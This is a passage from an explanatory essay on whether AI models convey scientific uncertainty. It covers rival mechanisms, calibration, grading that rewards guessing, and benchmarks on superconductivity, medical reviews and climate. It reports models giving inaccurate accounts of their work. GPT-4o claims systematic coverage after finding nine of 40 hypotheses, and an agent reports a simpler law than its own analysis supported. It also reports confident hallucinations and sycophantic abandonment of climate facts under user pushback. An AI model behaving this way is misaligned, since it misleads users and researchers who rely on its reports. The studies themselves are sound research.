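The terms 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂ are the rule's error rates under the two mechanisms. A rule that always chooses Mendel's mechanism is never wrong if that mechanism is right and always wrong if the coin-flip mechanism is right. A rule that chooses at random is wrong half the time in both cases. With three mechanisms and three different answers, the same argument raises the minimum to two thirds.

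This describes the worst case, so it does not mean that half of all such answers are wrong. Biologists have excellent reasons to prefer Mendel's rule, and a model that chose it would be right, but those reasons come from outside the second-generation counts. The proposition assumes that an answer is chosen from the data alone, whereas a language model has also learned from a large scientific literature, which includes descriptions of testcrosses. The proposition therefore applies most directly to new questions that neither the data nor the literature settles.

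The proposition applies to people as much as to machines, and it restricts only single answers. A scientist could still say that the share of round yellow peas in a testcross will be either 1/4 or 9/16, and that growing some would show which is correct.

### More data, calibration and lists

Six million second-generation peas would show the 9:3:3:1 ratio more precisely, but they wouldn't identify the true mechanism, because both explanations predict that ratio. The proof holds for any number of peas, which counts against the reply to McCormick that larger datasets and models will eventually pick out the right one. McCormick accepts that a larger dataset helps if it adds new kinds of observation, as a collection of every recorded pea cross surely would. The benefit then comes from the variety of the data, which researchers can look for deliberately.

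Good calibration, another proposed solution, would not be enough, because a network could be perfectly calibrated on second-generation peas and still be wrong about the testcross. An ensemble, which combines several models and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, helps when it reveals a disagreement, as McCormick acknowledges. But the pea networks disagreed only modestly, and a researcher who relied on that disagreement would have been far too confident in a wrong answer.

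A model can leave out a scientific disagreement even when it lists several factors instead of naming a single cause. Suppose a Victorian doctor had asked why a district had so much cholera and received a list of damp, smells, crowding and sewage. Every item is associated with cholera under both the miasma theory and the waterborne theory, so the list doesn't address what the theories disagree about. McCormick therefore counts some lists as narrative collapse too. To avoid it, a list must show which mechanisms exclude one another, what each one assumes, which conclusions hold under all of them and what evidence would distinguish them.

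Lists can also be incomplete. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave models puzzles for which a computer could list every hypothesis that fit the data. In one puzzle, 40 logical formulas fit a single observation. GPT-4o found nine and stopped, claiming it had covered the possibilities systematically.

### How often language models do this

McCormick's paper does not test a language model, so it does not show how often narrative collapse occurs. Other researchers have measured parts of the problem on artificial data.

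*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is the closest test. It gave twelve AI agents invented stories with matching datasets and asked about cause and effect. When the story and data could not identify an effect, the correct response was to decline to estimate it. Models that answered nearly all the identifiable questions correctly declined only about half of the unidentifiable ones.

In one story, farmers receive a subsidy that encourages them to irrigate. Soil permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil they lose. Comparing farmers with high and low subsidies gives the average effect of irrigation across all fields only with a further assumption, such as that irrigation does equal damage everywhere. The agents' most common reasoning error was to treat an effect as identified when it was not, usually because a variable like the subsidy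 seemed to get around the unmeasured one. A working economist might make the extra assumption, and McCormick would accept that as long as the report stated the assumption.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 96% in a realistic exam and 90% in a harder one on tasks graded as right or wrong, including those where it should decline. The weakest model scored 59% and 47%. So the failure isn't inevitable, at least in tidy problems where declining is a permitted answer.

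Listing every hypothesis that fits the data is a different skill from finding one. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 found nearly all the compatible hypotheses in small sets of causal diagrams and block arrangements. When there were 125 or 160 to find, all their proposals still fitted the data, but the models often repeated themselves and found only 58 to 79% of the set. On a small real dataset about yeast genes, GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every compatible hypothesis. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

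A model may also keep its answer after the evidence for it is removed. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the evidence behind the correct answers to questions about biological data. Agents built on Claude often noticed that it was missing, but they still earned 77% of the credit by giving the original answers. They may have been drawing on established biology, which can be reasonable. But when the researchers reversed the evidence to favour another answer, agents never mentioned a conflict in most of the runs where they kept the original one.

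### Partial evidence, interfaces and simplicity

Useful science often goes ahead without evidence that singles out one mechanism, as Victorian sanitary reform did. McCormick agrees that partial evidence can rule out explanations and justify provisional action, and applies the stricter standard only when someone claims to have discovered a mechanism. This narrows the argument considerably. A single suggestion from a model is unlikely to mislead a researcher who wants an idea to test, unless the researcher mistakes it for a finding.

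Critics could also blame narrative collapse on the interface, which could display several explanations, and McCormick partly agrees. But the interface can display only the explanations the system finds, and *HypoSpace* shows that models may miss many. In *CausalDS*, many agents gave an unsupported answer even though the answer format explicitly allowed them to decline.

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits. McCormick replies that this preference for simplicity is itself an assumption, and that a report should state it along with the alternatives it excludes. The peas illustrate the risk of relying on simplicity. The coin flips are arguably simpler than Mendel's rule because they need no hidden factors.

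In Chauhan's *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), an AI agent analysed a simulated object slowed by drag that grew with speed to the power of 1.6. Its own analysis favoured a power of about 1.54, but it reported linear drag, with a power of 1, because that was simpler. The wrong law still passed the prediction tests. Six of the 20 trials that could be fully graded ended with good predictions from the wrong mechanism. However, the study was unfinished and used only one type of agent.

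Models also tend toward simple answers when they propose hypotheses. On the hardest logical puzzles in *HypoSpace*, none of the seven models found any of the more complex formulas that fitted the data.

Finally, McCormick accepts that when two mechanisms give the same answer to a question, reporting either one does not harm the answer itself. But language models tend to add explanations that the question does not need. For example, "Clear the sewage, because bad air causes cholera" gives sound advice but adds an unsupported theory.

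### Mechanism cards, multiplicity statements and discriminating tests

McCormick proposes that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should attach a mechanism card, a short appendix. In it, they state what they assume about the mechanism and about how the measurements relate to it, which conclusions follow from those assumptions, and what remains open. They must also name at least one result that would rule the mechanism out. A card for Mendel's rule would list dominance and independent inheritance as assumptions, and a testcross whose offspring don't fall into four equal groups as a result that would count against the rule.

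If the data do not identify a single answer, the authors should add a multiplicity statement that lists the mechanisms that fit the data, or the range of answers they imply, and marks the conclusions that hold under all of them. For the second-generation peas, they would write that both explanations predict three quarters round peas but different testcross results.

The third proposal is to judge claims about mechanisms by tests that can tell rival mechanisms apart, such as experiments or new settings in which they predict different results. McCormick's example of good practice with a complex model is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It answers a narrow question, and its developers tested it against experimentally determined structures that they had not seen.

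No one appears to have tested mechanism cards, but Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*. Their agents analysed data generated by a hidden mechanism and proposed an explanation. The researchers checked whether the explanation implied the right changes under new conditions. In a trial with 40 tasks, they told two agents to record each finding with its conditions, its supporting evidence and what might disprove it. This raised scores by only about two percentage points, while giving the agents ready-made summaries of the patterns in the data raised them by ten.

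A mechanism card is meant to inform readers, so it could be useful even if it does not improve the explanation. But Xie and colleagues point out that keeping records cannot make up for evidence an agent has overlooked. A model that has missed a rival mechanism will probably leave it off the card too.

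## Guessing on factual tests: how well model confidence matches accuracy

A model that misses a rival explanation does less harm if it also signals that its answer may be wrong. Researchers can test for such signals with factual questions by comparing the model's confidence with an answer key. Results vary widely between models and depend heavily on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text.

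### Before and after post-training

For OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. The expected calibration error was 0.007 (less than one percentage point) before post-training and 0.074 afterwards, about ten times as large. Both versions scored about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so post-training damaged the model's calibration without reducing its knowledge.

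Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, pushes it towards good calibration. Whenever the model has given probability q to the piece of text that actually comes next, it incurs a loss of −ln q. Suppose that 70% of the training texts complete a sentence with A and 30% with B. A model that gives A a probability of q then has an average loss of:

average loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

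The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7. It rises to 0.93 at q = 0.95, so training reduces overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that if rescaling a model's probabilities would reduce its loss, training still has an easy improvement to make.

The training loss measures how well the model's predictions match the text, not whether the text is true. If 70% of the texts repeat a mistake, the model will learn to give that mistake a probability of 70%.

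Post-training often replaces this loss with a reward for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model may then earn the most reward by sounding certain, even when it has only a 70% chance of being right.

Tests on later models partly support this explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B, and counts answers that mean the same thing as one answer, even if their wording differs. The original model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimization), was much less well calibrated. The paper also reports that calibration can suffer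 when a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

But post-training doesn't always worsen calibration. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), post-trained versions of the Qwen3 models had lower calibration errors than the originals at every size tested, and their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. The GPT-4 result may therefore not hold for other models or training methods.

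### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call this kind of plausible falsehood a hallucination.

Some of these errors begin in pretraining. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from texts that mention it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's mathematics implies that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Famous people's birthdays appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

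That explains why a model lacks the knowledge, but it could still reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom do this because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns zero. Even guessing a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

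Nine of the ten widely used tests that the paper examines give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could earn less than a fair answer containing a hallucination. A developer who chooses between two otherwise identical models by their scores on such tests will pick the one that guesses when unsure.

The proposed remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. The test-maker chooses a confidence threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess then has an expected score of:

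p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, its expected score is −0.2 points, so it should decline. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

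Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the tests developers already compete on, because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests could outweigh dozens that reward bluffing. They also want each test to state its threshold openly, because without a stated penalty, a cautious model and a bold one may both be behaving correctly under different assumptions about what the penalty is.

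The algebra shows which strategy earns the most points, but not how much of real models' guessing comes from grading. Human raters' preference for confident answers could also cause guessing. Separating the two causes would require training otherwise identical models under different grading rules.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a factual test that does penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives each model a net score that rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and treats refusals as neutral. It also reports what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

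hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to answer correctly.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. The lowest rates in autumn 2026 were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Other scores from Artificial Analysis imply a much higher rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It got 66% of the questions right at one effort setting and had a net score of 48 at a higher one. If it performed equally well at both settings and the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Opus answered about 18% of the questions wrongly, or roughly half of the 34% it did not get right.

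These rates are not calibration scores, because they record whether a model answered and not how sure it was. Take a perfectly calibrated model facing 100 questions. It is 90% sure of its answers to 50 of them, 60% sure on 20 and 10% sure on the other 30. Its rate depends entirely on when it chooses to answer:

| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
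|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| When more than 50% sure | 57 | 13 | 30 | 30% | 44 |
| When more than 80% sure | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% | 40 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in all three rows. The most cautious policy has the lowest rate but not the highest score, because it skips 20 questions that the model would usually have answered correctly. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model too small to be a useful source of facts.

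Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, so its low rate did not come from refusing everything. The score and the rate together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Carbon got fewer questions right than Opus, but it also gave far fewer wrong answers.

Frequent guessing is therefore avoidable, at least on questions a model may decline to answer. Guessing can also fall quickly, as it did between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original version of the test in late 2025, but the comparison is inexact because Artificial Analysis has since removed the easiest questions.

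No language model can answer every question correctly, but that doesn't mean models must make up answers when they don't know. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct answer, which apparently includes "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count only false statements, and they point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucination completely by saying "I don't know" to everything else.

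### Confidence on very hard questions

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models on 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and graduates, wrote the questions. Each model gives an estimate of its confidence along with its answer. Researchers need this estimate to measure calibration directly.

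The exam uses a stricter variant of calibration error. It squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. If half the answers have a gap of 20 points and half have none, the ordinary error is 10 points and the stricter one is about 14.

Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from May 2026. The last column below, added for comparison, shows roughly the error each model would have had if it had claimed to be 100% sure of every answer.

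| Model | Correct (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 41 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24 | 67 | 76 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got more than half the questions wrong, yet its stated confidence was barely more informative than a claim of total certainty. GPT-5.4 Pro was about as accurate and much better calibrated.

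When the exam came out in early 2025, models typically scored below 10%, with calibration errors above 80. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, April 2025) reported much lower errors for two OpenAI reasoning models than for their predecessors. By late November 2026, the most accurate entry in the ranking had 54.8% correct and an error of 39, while the runner-up had 46.5% correct and an error of 20. Part of the drop in error follows automatically from higher accuracy. If a model always claims to be 90% sure, its error falls from 85 to 45 when its accuracy rises from 5% to 45%.

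The exam probably exaggerates overconfidence, because its organizers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had answered incorrectly. Imagine a calibrated model that is 70% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 70 right. If an examiner keeps only the 30 questions it missed, its accuracy on them is zero and its calibration error is 70 percentage points. The effect should be smaller for newer models, which were not used to select the questions, but they may share some of the older models' mistakes.

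Errors in the answer key also inflate the figures, because a model that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the key is wrong. According to an earlier copy of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's creators partly confirmed this, and the organizers have since revised the questions.

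### Training for accurate confidence

Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly, with what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. The pretraining loss described above is one example. Another is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is:

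p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The stated confidence q affects the expected penalty only through the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p, the chance that the answer is right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 60% and 0.40 for a stated confidence of 100%.

Under this rule alone, a model can avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%. Adding one point for a correct answer fixes this, because an honest model's expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p². The reward is then highest when the model gives its most probable answer and states its confidence truthfully.

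Mehul Damani and colleagues used a reward of this kind for reinforcement learning in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse. The Mistral comparison in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* is consistent with this, since the two well-calibrated versions had been trained with proper scoring rules and the badly calibrated one had not.

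*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a related approach, which aims to restore lost calibration with a further round of training. Direct preference optimization again produced the worst calibration among the methods the paper compares.

Researchers can also correct a model's confidence without retraining it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that needs no answer key and uses a model without post-training as a reference for a post-trained one. With the small model Gemma-3-12B as the reference, the method reduced the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%. On medical exam questions, it reduced the error of a post-trained Llama model from 25.2% to 5.4%. So even a badly calibrated model can retain much of the information needed to correct its confidence.

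### Uncertainty in a network's weights

Researchers also study how much a prediction depends on the exact values of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Scientists already do something similar with conventional simulations. Highfield describes how Peter Coveney, Wouter Edeling and others tested CovidSim, a simulation that influenced British lockdown policy in 2020, by running it thousands of times with different plausible inputs. In one scenario, the average death toll was almost double the figure from the single run in an influential report.

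A neural network has far too many weights for this. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) therefore vary the weights only along a few combinations that strongly affect how well the network fits its data. They draw many slightly different sets of weights, run the network with each, and use the spread of the predictions as an error bar.

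In one test, a network with about a million weights predicted the strength of concrete from its ingredients. With three combinations, the method's 90% ranges contained at least 90% of the measurements the researchers had held back. A version with the standard statistical scaling covered only about 60% of them, even with fifty combinations. However, the researchers kept adding combinations until the ranges covered enough of those same measurements, so the method's success was partly guaranteed.

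The results were less encouraging for a small language model that writes chemical formulas. The unaltered model produced 8,692 valid molecules in 10,000 attempts. Varying its weights along one combination reduced that number to 6,863, and varying them along three reduced it to 4,435. Edeling and Coveney present this as a study of the model's sensitivity, since the model was already reasonably well calibrated, and leave large language models to future work. The method also starts from a single trained network, so its error bars cannot include a theory that the network never learned.

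### Questions without an answer key

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence and measuring its calibration both require questions with known answers, and in 1955 nobody knew what caused ulcers. A model trained on that decade's papers would probably have favoured acid as the cause, even if it was well calibrated on exam questions.

A well-informed physician asked in 1955 what causes ulcers could have given a better answer than "I don't know" by naming acid, stress and bacteria as possible causes and describing the evidence for each. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out other ways of expressing uncertainty, such as hedging or asking a question. AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam score replies against a single correct answer, so they cannot show whether a model would give several plausible answers and the evidence for each.

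## Superconductivity, medical reviews and climate: does the answer match the state of the evidence?

How certain an answer should be depends on the evidence. Physicists still disagree about why certain ceramics superconduct, so a good answer would include the rival theories. Many medical trials are too small or too flawed to show whether a treatment works, and in those cases the answer should be that nobody knows. Climate scientists have established that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, which should be stated without false doubt. Researchers have tested language models on all three kinds of question and found that the models sometimes express too much certainty and sometimes too little.

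### Why physicists disagree about superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance. In ordinary superconductors, such as lead, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs, and physicists have had a good theory of this since 1957. In 1986 researchers discovered superconductivity in a cuprate, a ceramic containing copper and oxygen. Some cuprates superconduct at up to about −140 °C, which is too warm for the 1957 theory to explain. Electrons form pairs in cuprates too, but physicists disagree about what binds them. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) explain why the dispute has lasted so long in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*. The most common measurements are indirect and fit several theories, the calculations that could decide between them are exceptionally hard, and the best explanation may differ from one family of materials to another.

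### Nine mechanisms in 5,446 papers

Cheng and colleagues used language models to map this dispute. They collected 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 17,937 papers. Software sorted the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the topics into nine possible mechanisms. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each mechanism, guided by about 25 examples from experts. The model found that 5,446 papers supported at least one mechanism, and these papers supported 1.79 mechanisms on average.

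The scores show that the range of answers widened as evidence came in. Atomic vibrations were the main explanation in the early literature. After cuprates were discovered, support grew quickly for magnetic fluctuations and for strong repulsion between electrons. Magnesium diboride, a new superconductor in the early 2000s, strengthened the case for vibrations again, and iron-based superconductors did the same for magnetism later that decade. Some ideas lost support, including one involving an exotic magnetic state called a spin liquid.

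GPT-5 mini had to give every paper nine separate scores, so it could hardly have reduced this dispute to a single explanation. The study therefore shows that a model can help preserve a range of answers when researchers build that range into the task, but not how the same model would answer a student who asked why cuprates superconduct.

Cheng and colleagues also tried giving more weight to influential papers and newer techniques:

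weighted score = Z × score × citations × average of e^(−0.05 × age of technique)

Z is a constant, and the average runs over the techniques in the paper. A technique from 2016 counts about 4.5 times as much as one from 1986. With these weights, the cuprate literature gave more support to charge density waves, regular ripples in the density of electrons. For superconductors made of a single element, support moved away from atomic vibrations and towards other mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this shift reflects new interpretations that are starting to emerge. But vibrations are the textbook explanation for those metals, so the weighting may have made researchers appear to disagree when they mostly agree.

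The scores stayed about the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the temperature. Switching models made the most difference, though all the models came from OpenAI. These checks used 50 randomly chosen papers. If the sample was typical of the highly cited papers, only about 15 supported any mechanism. The checks also measured only consistency, and a model can misread a paper the same way every time.

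Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully separate a paper's findings from its authors' interpretations, and that it cannot tell an approving citation from a critical one. They found it hard to agree on the literature among themselves. They also warn that a mechanism with few papers behind it may still be correct. For example, a similar count of ulcer research in 1950 would have shown overwhelming support for acid as the cause.

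### Specialists grade six systems

Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, put questions about cuprates to AI systems. Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions, and the researchers collected answers from six systems in December 2024. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini could search the web, while Google's NotebookLM and a system the researchers built drew on a library of 1,726 papers. Nine specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. They gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for balance, meaning whether it presented several views where the field disagrees, and graded completeness, brevity and supporting evidence on the same scale.

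NotebookLM scored highest on both balance and completeness, by margins too large to attribute to chance. *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, a summary by two members of the team (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), reports that the custom system and Gemini were also in the top three on both measures.

Guo and colleagues conclude that grounding answers in a curated library improves them, but their statistics make this less clear. The custom system used the same library as NotebookLM, yet its completeness scores did not differ significantly from those of any of the four web-based systems. The researchers had also told NotebookLM to summarise the major points of view, so its high marks for balance may be due as much to that instruction as to the papers. Many of the researchers work at Google, which makes NotebookLM, although blind grading reduces the risk of favouritism.

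Even the best answers were incomplete. In one case, the systems were asked for evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a composition at which the material would change from one phase to another at absolute zero. The specialists expected ten kinds of evidence, and the best systems mentioned only a few. The systems' library contained other relevant papers that did not use the words "quantum critical point", and the systems failed to connect them to the question. An answer can therefore omit relevant evidence simply because it is described in different terms.

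NotebookLM also made the opposite mistake. One question was about the symmetry of the electron pairs in cuprates. In d-wave pairing, the strength of the pairing varies with direction and falls to zero in some directions, while in the simplest s-wave pairing it is the same in every direction. NotebookLM correctly identified d-wave as the best supported, but it also presented early evidence for s-wave pairing in some cuprates as though the question were still open, when later papers in its own library had overturned that view.

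The specialists thought NotebookLM sometimes offered too many viewpoints, though they added that this could alert students to how unsettled the field is. More broadly, they complained that the systems mixed speculation with accepted findings in an authoritative tone. If a system presents five theories with equal confidence, readers learn that physicists disagree, but not which theories most physicists have abandoned.

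These systems are two years old. The study graded only first replies, and several specialists said the answers improved when they asked follow-up questions.

### When medical trials cannot give an answer

In medicine, expert reviewers often state that the evidence is too weak for a conclusion. The international non-profit Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, in which experts gather the studies of a treatment, judge their quality and combine their results. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned 100 of these reviews into a test called MedEvidence.

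Each of its 284 questions asks whether some outcome, such as the number of strokes, is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model reads the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion, or only their abstracts if the full text is not freely available. It then chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the evidence but could not reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" means they had too little to analyse.

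The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 agreed on 60%. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower". They did somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", where every model performed poorly. Even the more accurate models seldom chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference".

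"No difference" is a finding about a treatment, while "uncertain effect" means that the treatment could help, harm or do nothing. One question compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for people at school who had been in contact with a Covid-19 case. Those tested daily could keep attending. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain, because many staff test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. None of the 24 models gave that answer. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a trial result that infections with symptoms were 4% less common with daily testing. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 25% less common to 22% more common, so the trial had not ruled out a substantial effect in either direction.

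DeepSeek V3 could also be too uncertain. Another question was whether placing a drain after surgery affects the formation of lymphocysts, pockets of trapped fluid. The reviewers combined two studies and found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 identified an apparent conflict between the studies, did not combine them and answered "uncertain effect". Again, all 24 models missed the reviewers' answer. A model that expressed more doubt would have done better on the school question but worse on questions like this one.

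Polzak and colleagues argue that models lack scientific scepticism. Part of their evidence is that accuracy depended heavily on whether the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with it and 41% when none did. But the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each study implied. If it misread a study that agreed with the review, it could count that study as disagreeing and then get the final answer wrong for the same reason. Some of the gap could therefore reflect poor reading instead of too much trust in weak studies.

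A separate result supports the researchers' interpretation better. Models were more accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain, and instructions to assess each study's design and quality did not remove this pattern. Those instructions helped some of the weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%.

The test also cannot detect when a model drops a hedge, because its answer key treats "may reduce" and "reduces" as the same answer. The researchers excluded conclusions in which the reviewers reported a difference but said they were very unsure of it. In those cases, a model would need to report both the direction of the effect and doubt about it. Each answer comes from one team of reviewers. Polzak and colleagues suggest adding the judgements of several experts, since a second team might have disagreed with the first about when to call the evidence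 uncertain.

No later benchmark appears to have repeated this test with current models. GPT-6 Astra's high scores in the CausalDS tests of cause and effect suggest that newer models may be better at recognising when trials are inconclusive. But those tests used invented datasets, and weighing real trials also requires judging missing data, bias and precision.

### Climate facts under pressure

The basic facts of climate change leave much less room for judgement. UNESCO and University College London tested AI models on these facts for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented on 16 November 2026 at the COP31 climate conference in Türkiye. They tested up to 33 models in 13 languages, according to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026).

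Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, reports that 15 models together answered 90% of neutral questions about climate science correctly. But eight out of ten changed their responses when a user mildly disagreed or introduced a plausible but invented claim. Some even endorsed the statement that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

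This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, calls it a design flaw and says models are "incentivised to agree with their user". It distorts the range of answers because the evidence a model reports depends on who is asking. A user who already doubts climate science receives a weaker account of it than one who asks neutrally.

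A chatbot's answer may depend on the user even if the user never challenges it. The news outlet The Nerve reports that an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness found that chatbots' answers varied widely with the information they had about the user. The chatbots gave climate denial content to people who had expressed doubts about vaccines and Covid-19.

The UNESCO study also tested models on 656 questions about how climate policies work together, checking the answers against En-ROADS, a simulation of the world's energy and climate. The models got 33.8% right, compared with 33.3% expected from random guessing. This is a different weakness from giving in to users. Someone who has just received a correct explanation of the greenhouse effect has little reason to suspect that the same model's policy advice is barely better than chance.

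### Three models that did not retreat

A study of three small models, *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested whether models shift to false balance when a user sounds sceptical. Cheon collected 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, whose internal workings are open to inspection.

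Each question came in neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical versions. Some questions asked about established facts, and others contained a common myth that the model should correct. Cheon first had an automatic judge grade each answer, but the scores hardly changed between versions. Cheon then counted phrases that assert the scientific consensus, hedge, or present two sides as comparable, and this measure was more sensitive to the differences between versions.

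None of the models shifted towards false balance on climate when users were sceptical. Llama used consensus phrases nearly three times as often with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones, and its hedges and two-sided phrases did not increase. Qwen asserted the consensus somewhat more often but in a softer tone. Mistral's answers barely changed. Differences in phrase counts could reflect a change of style rather than position, so Cheon also had a judge compare pairs of Llama's answers to the same question. The judge found the answer to the strongly sceptical user more assertive in 63.6% of pairs.

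Cheon then used a simple classifier to tell from each model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. It made no errors at the best layers of Llama and Qwen, but was right only 72% of the time for Mistral. Mistral may therefore hold steady because its internal activity barely reflects the user's doubt, which is the "wrong reason" in the paper's title. If so, a clearer or more persistent challenge might still change its answer.

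Llama's reaction is not ideal either, because a user's doubts add no new evidence about the climate and so give the model no reason to sound more certain. Greater firmness is fairly harmless when the model is right about a settled question. But if Llama reacted the same way to doubts about a contested theory of superconductivity, it would wrongly narrow the range of plausible answers. Cheon did not test any contested questions.

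Llama was also less firm outside climate. Its corrections of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when users were strongly sceptical about vaccines. Qwen's answers to factual questions about vaccines held up about as well as its answers on climate. So one model's result on one scientific topic may not apply to another.

### Why the climate studies differ

Much of the disagreement between the UNESCO study and Cheon's probably comes from how users pressed the models. In Cheon's main test, the user expressed doubt while asking the question. In the UNESCO study, users disagreed or supplied false claims, and the models reportedly changed their answers. Contradicting a model gives it a specific objection to agree with, whereas a sceptical tone gives it much less.

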